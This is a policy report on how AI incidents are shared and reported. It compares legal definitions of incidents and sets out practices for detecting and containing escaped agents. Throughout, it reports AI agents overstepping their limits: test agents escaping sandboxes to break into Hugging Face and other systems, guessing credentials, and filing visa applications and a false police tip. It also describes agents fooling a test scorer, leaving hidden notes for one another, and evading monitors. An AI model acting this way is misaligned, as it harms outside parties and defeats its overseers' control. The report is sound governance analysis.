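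Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. Many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and several industries have their own sharing centres. Meserole runs one of the existing channels, so his preference is unsurprising, but he has a point that trust takes time to build. However, it isn't clear that the existing channels connect with each other. Water utilities aren't part of the Forum's agreement, for example, and the developer whose model is being used to attack them isn't part of a water industry centre. An AI-ISAC would be worth having if it connected the two groups, but much less so if it only gave them another place to send the same warning.

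### The cryptographic weaknesses

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had to share the finding but could not safely publish it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had promptly told the US government and then worked with it to decide what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how prompt they were.

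The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA's guidance told these operators to remove several widely used encryption methods.

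Two days before this, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum algorithms themselves. The agencies did not make clear whether they meant that research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the new discovery from the US through classified channels, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery and Anthropic's research were separate (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies confirmed this on 5 December, but conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

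Some people outside government knew more. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounts that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure provider, said his company had received a briefing. The chief executive advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected both of the main kinds of encryption on the web. Others had to guess, including the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who examined which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred a possible attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Whether or not he is right, his method shows that removing dangerous detail can only go so far, because instructions specific enough to follow also give clues about the flaw.

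Soghoian's main worry is that frightened organisations will rush to change their encryption, which would cost more and break more than a planned change. He also questions the government's motives, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. He thinks the official process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The Forum publishes a list of what recipients may do with shared information, but the companies and the government have published no comparable limits on how agencies may use these findings.

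Telling the government first was still probably right. No company could fix this with an overnight software update, and the government could press many organisations to move at once. The secrecy about methods is also easy to defend, but the poor public explanation is harder to excuse. The US agencies could have said on 2 December that Anthropic's published research was a separate matter, as the British agency did a day later without naming any algorithm.

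### The PHP leak

The PHP case involved a more familiar kind of secret, a software flaw with a fix on the way. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and they stayed unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, turned the bugs into working attacks and told the PHP Foundation.

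The fixes were due on 21 October under an embargo, an agreement among those who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a set time. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that news of the flaws leaked a day early. Chainguard, a software security company, shipped fixes before the embargo ended, and its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

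Other evidence supports Chainguard's account of the facts. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release. If these reports are right, somebody was trying the attack before the public leak. That does not show that Chainguard was right to move early, because although an early fix protects the company's own customers, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then use it on everyone still waiting for a fix.

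When the official fixes arrived, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed. Even so, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Having the fixes within a day of the leak probably limited the damage.

AI developers seem to have more to learn from the earlier failure. Maintainers had the warning in 2024 and understandably left the bugs alone while nobody could exploit them, but that judgement no longer held once better tools appeared. A sharing arrangement therefore needs someone to circulate new findings and someone to reopen old ones marked "not exploitable" when more capable models appear.

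### Who should belong

The Forum's case for a small membership is based on usefulness as much as secrecy. A narrow subject brings together the teams that build safeguards, so they can exchange material they need. With six members, it is also easier to trace a leak and notice who never contributes. The PHP embargo shows how one participant can disrupt the timing for everyone else.

But a small group leaves out many organizations that need the information. Smaller developers may face the same jailbreaks with fewer staff to find them. Developers that release open weights need warnings especially early, because they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Some of them are Chinese companies, which US developers may be reluctant or legally unable to include. Independent evaluators could build better tests using the attacks that members share. The Forum lists support for independent evaluations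 among its nine permitted uses, but evaluators are not parties to the agreement. The likely victims are also outside the group. Hugging Face, for example, was not a member in July 2026, so a warning shared only within the Forum would not have reached it.

The Forum plans to widen access, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring ways to share information with governments. It also hopes to distribute safety resources that are too sensitive to publish. These plans are sensible but limited, because likely victims would be among the last to get access.

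Evaluators and infrastructure operators don't need the same material as developers. Birch needs a working version of Alder's attack, an evaluator needs a test, and the water company needs to know which controllers to isolate. The argument for sharing with only a few recipients is strong for the working attack and fairly weak for the information about controllers. In late May, when OpenAI's team noticed its agents reaching the internet without permission, the company could have sent large hosting services a short notice of what to look for, without any attack code. Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the July intrusion, and its staff might have given them higher priority if they had known that stray AI agents were a possibility.

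## Deciding which events must be reported

A reporting duty needs a clearer definition of which events count than a voluntary sharing arrangement does. A borderline warning shared voluntarily wastes little of anyone's time, but a developer that can't tell whether it must report an event usually has a commercial reason to decide that it doesn't have to. In 2026, companies, officials and lawyers applied the same few definitions to the same events and reached different answers.

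### The four main definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The harm doesn't have to be severe. The definition doesn't require anyone to report incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD uses it in a reporting framework meant as a global benchmark.

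The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" lists similar events but sets a higher threshold. It covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also has a category for cybersecurity breaches.

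California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define it identically, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. It has four parts:

- The weights clause covers unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results.
- The catastrophe clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
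- The loss-of-control clause covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm.

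The US guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise rules, controls or security measures the operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The rules can be implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that was not a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The guidance is voluntary, so neither definition creates a duty to report.

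### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security laws or policies. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident because an AI system is its source rather than its target.

*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the cybersecurity definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. An agent with a valid password and permission to use it might never act "without lawful authority", even when it makes payments its operator would have forbidden. The agencies list unauthorised payments as a possible control incident, along with unauthorised messages to outsiders and tampering with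 physical machinery.

The same event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. In July OpenAI had a control incident, and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident as a result. Anthropic's stray visa applications were probably only a control incident, since the State Department reported no compromise of its systems. A thief who copies a model's weights causes only a cybersecurity incident.

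The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an adversary instructs. If a malicious web page contains instructions to forward a user's files and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, even though the user is still harmed. OpenAI's July case counts as uninstructed. The company told its models to attack software, but only inside the test, and it says it neither instructed nor foresaw what they did next (HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026)).

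Google's case is a little harder to classify. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, partly by guessing credentials that it believed the test allowed it to use. This was probably a control incident too, because the guidance's criterion is what the operator directed, and the model's belief doesn't seem to matter.

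### The choices inside a definition

A definition of a reportable event can require actual harm or only a higher risk of it. Harm is easier to verify. Two companies can agree that a death happened, but they may well disagree about whether a deceptive model has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. However, requiring harm delays the report until prevention has failed.

The next decision is how much harm an event must cause before it has to be reported. California's threshold varies with the cause. One injured person is enough if a model gets out of control, but if a user deliberately kills people with a model's help, the catastrophe clause requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators may have wanted to keep ordinary crime out of the system, which is reasonable, but a threshold that depends on the final toll is hard to apply on the first day. The EU has a similar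 difficulty with infringements of fundamental rights, since almost any unlawful decision by an AI system could count as one. The Commission's draft guidance limits reporting to significant, large-scale interference with those rights, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

Definitions also differ in which causes they cover. The OECD and the EU accept indirect causes, and the EU's draft guidance considers reasonably foreseeable misuse alongside intended use. The definition of a control incident excludes misuse, because in those cases somebody instructed the agent. That makes sense for guidance about agents that escape their operators' control, but a general reporting law that copied the definition would miss cases where people use AI to hurt others.

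The most contested choice in 2026 was whether to count events during training, testing and internal use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. A definition limited to released products would not have covered that period. The only exception for testing in California's definition is the narrow one in the deception clause.

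Reporting rules also need to set out how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list two open problems here, which are deciding when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could count as one incident, two (May and August) or 20. The choice affects which events must be reported as well as the statistics, because small harms to many users may cross a reporting threshold when counted together, even if none would alone.

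However well a law defines an incident, only the companies it applies to must report. Matias and Zhang argue that laws based on the computing power used in training miss much of the risk from agents and from open-weight models, whose developers can't observe what happens on other people's machines. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

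### Five events under the four definitions

The table applies the definitions to five invented events. "Unclear" means that a competent lawyer could argue either way.

| Event | OECD incident | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | US control incident or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal model weights and nobody is hurt | Probably not; the AI system is what they stole, not what caused harm | Unclear; no listed harm clearly fits, but the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches | No; requires death or injury | No; people did it |
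| An agent leaves its test environment and damages nothing | No | Probably not, and the research exemption may apply | Probably not, unless the deception clause applies | Control incident, if the actions are significant |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, with no harm yet | No | Probably not | Unclear; depends on whether catastrophic risk materially increased | Probably a control incident, if the model is acting as an agent |
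| A user kills three people with a model's help | Yes | Yes, if the model's help led to the deaths | No; below the catastrophe threshold | No; a person instructed it |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it | No | No | Probably not | Near miss, if it came close enough |

No event in the table qualifies under all four definitions. None of them clearly covers the theft of model weights, which is perhaps the most surprising result. A thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely, so the authority would want to know about the theft long before anyone got hurt.

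Birch's water pump case gives an equally odd result. The OECD would call the nine-hour stoppage an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. But if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed well below $1 billion, Birch wouldn't have to report it to California. In the EU, a nine-hour disruption is hard to call irreversible, so Birch's duty to report might depend on the Commission's non-binding view that cybersecurity breaches count. US guidance wouldn't treat it as a control incident, because a person gave the instructions.

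### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

California officials said that the July attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, Scott Wiener, blamed Governor Newsom for vetoing an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Unlike the officials, LawAI finds it "far from clear" whether the incident triggered the state laws.

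Only the deception clause might apply. The other three don't, because nobody died or was injured and no one has reported damage near $1 billion. But the agents did get around OpenAI's controls, apparently to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself, so the exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply. However, getting past a control isn't always deceptive, and fooling a scorer is different from evading a monitor. The clause also requires evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk. The officials' answer seems defensible, though a stricter regulator could have defended the opposite one.

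OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The attack fits the Commission's cybersecurity category very well but fits the Act's own list poorly, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no obvious serious harm to property. Neither would cover an agent that did something equally unwelcome without breaching a system, such as filing visa applications.

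Two other OpenAI cases show how hard it is to predict what a company will formally report. In May, OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, a site where programmers publish code. The site's operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal EU report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* added that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

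By early September, however, OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over, although nobody had shown any measurable harm there (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The RubyGems event did more damage but had no report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that a narrow reading of the Act would have looked bad just after the company had promised to disclose more. If so, the company's public position influenced the filing at least as much as the definition did.

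### The EU's research exemption

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. According to a recital, the exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. It doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

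Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. Küsters also concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack likely falls outside the reporting rules, because the exemption covers testing before release. This is the natural reading of the text, since OpenAI was running a test and says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

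The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that advanced developers have duties from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a narrower position from an unnamed official, who told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

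The comparison has some force. A rule that protects experiments inside a laboratory needn't protect their effects outside it, and OpenAI's agents were no longer testing anything for OpenAI once they were inside another company's servers. But the text exempts an "activity" without specifying when an escaped test stops counting as a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that applying the Act to unreleased models raises complex questions because it is product legislation built around the moment of reaching the market.

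Another argument depends on which models were involved. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* describes them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. The exemption for work before release is much weaker for a model that customers can already use. A model that a company's own staff use for real work may also count as in service before any customer sees it. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in advanced models, has set out the case that internal deployment triggers the Act. On that reading, the Act would cover a coding agent that a developer's engineers rely on every day, but probably not a model that had only run in tests.

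OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the Code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life. Signatories, unlike developers that refuse to sign, may therefore have promised to report events that the Act exempts.

Even if the official's test is good law, it has a practical weakness, because a developer would have to know where its escaped agents had gone before it knew whether it had to report. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a company with no European business, the same failure inside OpenAI might never have become reportable. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report the escape itself, and they could do so without subjecting ordinary research to the rest of the Act.

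Bloomberg reported that the AI Office may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (as cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Those cases would probably force an official answer on the exemption.

GovAI proposes rewriting the reporting rules in the EU and in US states to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The events of 2026 strongly support this change, because most of the breakouts that alarmed governments happened in tests, and developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards for such tests.

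### The dispute over near misses

The Frontier Model Forum wants reporting limited to a "qualifying" event that meets criteria set in advance. If the list of criteria is short, an engineer on call can decide whether to report without consulting a lawyer, and two companies with the same problem should report it the same way. An authority that receives a report also knows that something serious has happened.

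A duty to report near misses would make all of this harder. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A company running thousands of agents could in good faith count all of its blocked network requests as near misses, or none of them. Some companies might also look less carefully for near misses, since they can't report what they don't notice. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) also warns that rules which unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed.

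The usual argument for requiring reports of near misses is that very rare disasters leave an authority with almost nothing to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of AI disaster happens on average once every ten years, and that 100 near misses occur for each disaster. An authority that hears only about disasters has an 82% chance of receiving no reports in its first two years. If the danger then doubles, it still has a 67% chance of receiving none over the next two years, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence that the danger hasn't grown. An authority that also hears about near misses would expect about 20 reports in the first period and 40 in the second, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce.

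The calculation assumes that near misses and disasters have the same causes, and that companies report near misses at a steady rate. Neither assumption is certain. A jump from 20 to 40 reported near misses might only mean that one developer bought better monitoring. Advocates of narrow definitions are right to distrust the totals, especially in the first few years.

Individual reports can still be valuable even when the totals are not. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had accessed the internet without authorisation. Under the October definitions, this would probably have been a control incident, and the agents' notes to one another were arguably near misses. A report at that time would have reached an authority more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But the warning never reached the right people even inside OpenAI, so a legal duty to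 report would have helped only if it had made somebody pass the warning on.

Supporters of near-miss reporting can also point out that narrow definitions haven't produced the promised consistency. As of the end of November, Fischer and Presta could find no breakout that had clearly met the state-law threshold. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its working definition of an incident.

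European developers that signed the Code already have to consider near misses. The AI Act doesn't mention them, but Hennis found that the Code requires signatories to consider them when they identify risks, when they decide whether to update a model's safety report, and when they judge whether its risks are still acceptable. A company that does this conscientiously has a record of its near misses. Sending the important ones to an authority would take much less work than starting from nothing, although someone there would still have to read them.

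*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, treats how to sort incident information as one of the choices California must make early. A sensible compromise would be to name a few kinds of near miss and require a short report on each. An agent getting past at least one barrier, an attempt to copy model weights and a model deceiving its monitors would be good candidates. Companies could send a monthly count of attempts that the outermost barrier stopped. The engineer on call would then have a list to check, as the Forum wants, and the authority would learn of problems before anyone was hurt.

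This compromise would still miss Alder's discovery of the maintenance-log trick in March, because no agent had misbehaved and no attacker had tried it.

### Apollo Research's alternative

Apollo Research's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's argument that its system is safe. The proposal would make reporting compulsory after deployment, and it models the scheme on sectors that pose extreme risks to national security, such as civilian nuclear power and aviation.

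Suppose Alder's argument has three claims: its model refuses requests to break into industrial control systems, a filter catches any harmful answer that gets through, and staff close an attacker's account within an hour. The log trick disproves the claim about refusals and, if the filter also missed the answer, the claim about the filter. Alder would therefore have an incident to report in March, even though nobody was harmed and no agent was involved. The authority could also see that what remained of the argument was a promise to close accounts quickly.

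Whether a blocked escape counts as an incident depends on what the developer claimed. It counts if the developer claimed that its agents don't try to leave their test environments, but if the claim was only that the firewall would stop them, the attempt is evidence that the claim is true. The theft of weights would almost certainly count, because any serious argument for a closed model depends on outsiders not having a copy. Unlike the definitions in the table, this approach wouldn't require legislators to foresee each new kind of failure, because the list of reportable events would change whenever a developer revised its argument.

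This approach depends heavily on the quality of the argument. A careful developer that makes forty precise claims will report often, while a careless one that says its model is "acceptably safe" may never report anything. The authority would have to read the arguments in advance and reject the vague ones, which takes more expertise than checking whether an event caused a death. Its statistics would also be of little use, because each company would be reporting against a different standard. The rule also needs a minimum for how much an event must weaken the argument, or every disappointing test result would count as an incident.

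Given the events of 2026, restricting the scheme to deployed systems would leave a serious gap. A developer could apply the same method to its tests by writing down why it believes its agents can't get out. OpenAI's argument for running ExploitGym would presumably have included the claim that the agents worked in isolation, which the messages that agents were leaving one another in May would have contradicted.

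## Detecting, containing and recovering from an incident

Somebody has to stop an escaped agent, whether or not it meets a legal definition. That person often has minutes or hours to decide how, usually before they know what the agent has done. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for this work, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Companies that deploy such agents may use them too. The table lists the practices in the order they would be carried out and adds the decision at each step, who should make it and a sign that the step is failing.

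| Step | Federal practice | Decision | Who should decide | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | What may the agent reach, and who may stop it? | The executive responsible for the project | Staff don't know who may shut down a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure monitors | Is the alert real? | The responder on call | Outsiders find incidents first |
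| Judge severity | Part of practice 2 | How urgent is it, and who must know? | The responder may raise the rating; only someone outside the project may lower it | Staff confirm an alert and nothing changes |
| Preserve evidence | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | What must staff copy before it disappears? | A forensic lead, who may not delay an urgent shutdown | The only record is one the agent could edit |
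| Contain | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Freeze, isolate or terminate? | The responder for one run; an executive for a whole project | The activity continues elsewhere |
| Notify affected parties | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Who needs to act today? | A named incident lead | Victims learn from the news |
| Find causes | Analysis under practice 5 | What would have prevented this? | A reviewer from outside the team | The explanation stops at one person's mistake |
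| Restart | 7. Verify and strengthen containment | Does the repair hold? | An executive who knows the remaining risks | The behaviour comes back |

Practices 9 and 10 cover notice to government and publication. The practices don't have to be carried out in numbered order. Practice 8, for example, follows recovery in the agencies' list, but someone whose password an agent has stolen needs to know well before the developer finishes rebuilding its servers.

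*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be personally involved in pausing and restarting projects. This could cause delay if staff take it to mean that an executive must approve every shutdown. The responder on call should decide whether to stop one run at three in the morning, leaving executives to decide whether to pause a project for weeks. The table's other assignments are suggestions, based on who is likely to have the relevant information at the time.

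### Preparation

Technical preparation mostly means deciding what an agent can reach. The agencies advise giving it only the access its task requires, if possible through a list of approved network addresses with everything else blocked. Any necessary connection should pass through a gateway that staff monitor. In Anthropic's visa test, a list containing only the practice form's address would have kept the model off the real State Department site, and the test would have failed when the practice form didn't load.

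Testing how an agent behaves on the internet requires giving it internet access, so testers depend much more on the gateway and on whoever is watching it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately put it online.

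The agencies also recommend discarding servers after one use and limiting communication between agents. Both measures make it harder for one agent to leave notes for another, as OpenAI's agents did. Operators should also close any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. If an agent runs on its own copy of the weights outside the developer's servers, the developer can no longer stop it by switching those servers off.

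Staff also need a plan. The agencies want each developer to write a control policy that sets out planned responses to defined scenarios, and to automate those responses where it can. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends listing every automated identity a system uses, such as its service accounts and access keys. He also recommends a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking the service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

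Birch, the fictional developer whose model helped an attacker stop a town's water pumps, might begin its decision tree with blocking the attacker's account. That affects nobody else, so the engineer on call can do it immediately. Refusing all questions about industrial controllers would also obstruct honest engineers, including the water company's, so it needs a manager's approval and an end date. Withdrawing the model would cut off every hospital and business that relies on it. Birch's executives should decide in advance what would justify withdrawing it, because it will be hard to think clearly about that while the pumps are off.

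If one company builds a model and another runs agents on it, they have to divide the work of responding to an incident. The customer knows what its agent was supposed to do and can stop it fastest, but only the developer can check whether other customers' agents are doing the same thing. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, treats the responsibilities of providers and consumers as a separate topic in its response guide.

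### Detection

Developers monitor their models in layers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for patterns the fast filters may miss.

These systems miss some incidents that people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That share may not apply to agent escapes, because customers have good reason to complain when a cloud service breaks, whereas a stranger who receives a false message from an agent may not realise there is anything to report. The figure also excludes incidents that nobody noticed. Still, it supports the agencies' advice to set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report problems, as long as someone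 checks the channel every day, including weekends.

Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models during tests because of the volume of data, Johnson reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of that volume. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did during a task. The search found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, but it left out some transcripts of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January, in the omitted transcripts.

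The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years to review them all.

AI monitors are therefore unavoidable at this scale, but the agencies caution against relying on them alone. People can read a random sample of what a monitor did not flag, and can plant harmless test events to see whether it raises an alarm. Anthropic's first search suggests another easy check, which is whether the monitor received all the records.

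Making a monitor more sensitive gives staff more false alarms to check. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day and one of them does something dangerous. If the monitor catches 95% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, staff will receive about 101 alerts a day, of which roughly one is real. At 30 minutes an alert, checking them all takes about 50 hours of work a day. A second automated review can reduce the number of alerts, but each layer of review may also discard the real one.

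### The delays in Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data access, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

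Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The model had filed one in May and 19 in August. A model had also submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia police website. It did so on 18 July, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, and Anthropic gave notice on 7 October, according to CBS News (2026) in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

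The table calculates the delays, taking "late September" as 21 to 30 September. It includes the January break-in for comparison.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a cybersecurity test | January | August | By 9 September | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 113 to 152 days | 8 to 17 days |
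| Nineteen more applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 21 to 60 days | 8 to 17 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 65 to 74 days | 7 to 16 days |

Detection took up at least 80% of the 81 days between the police tip and the notice, so a strict deadline that started at discovery would have shortened the total only a little. Better monitoring could have saved more than two months. It might also have prevented most of the visa applications, since 19 of the 20 came after the first had gone unnoticed for at least two months. Those 19 also came after Anthropic had publicly reported, on 30 July, that its models had reached real systems from inside tests. Any changes it had made to its cybersecurity tests by then evidently didn't stop a model in a form-filling test from reaching a real one.

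The search of 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic published on 9 September, hadn't found these cases either, because it was a search for break-ins and Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe. A developer can't treat finding no cases of one kind of behaviour as evidence that nothing else went wrong.

Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right, though partly because of luck. In one case, an Anthropic model made a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the tip began "I may have information regarding this case". Police systems sent it to a spam folder. If a detective had read it, it could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Hoefer notes that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months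 in detecting and reporting the tip.

The one or two weeks between detection and notice are harder to judge. Anthropic had several incidents to sort out and presumably wanted to check them, but the police needed very little information to discard a false tip.

### Severity

Once responders know that an alert is real, they have to decide how serious it is. NIST, the NSA and CISA tell developers to set criteria and a scoring system for incidents and near misses in advance, but leave severity scores for future work. In China, guidelines from TC260, a national standards committee, go a little further and sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification across the industry, so companies may rate the same incident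 very differently.

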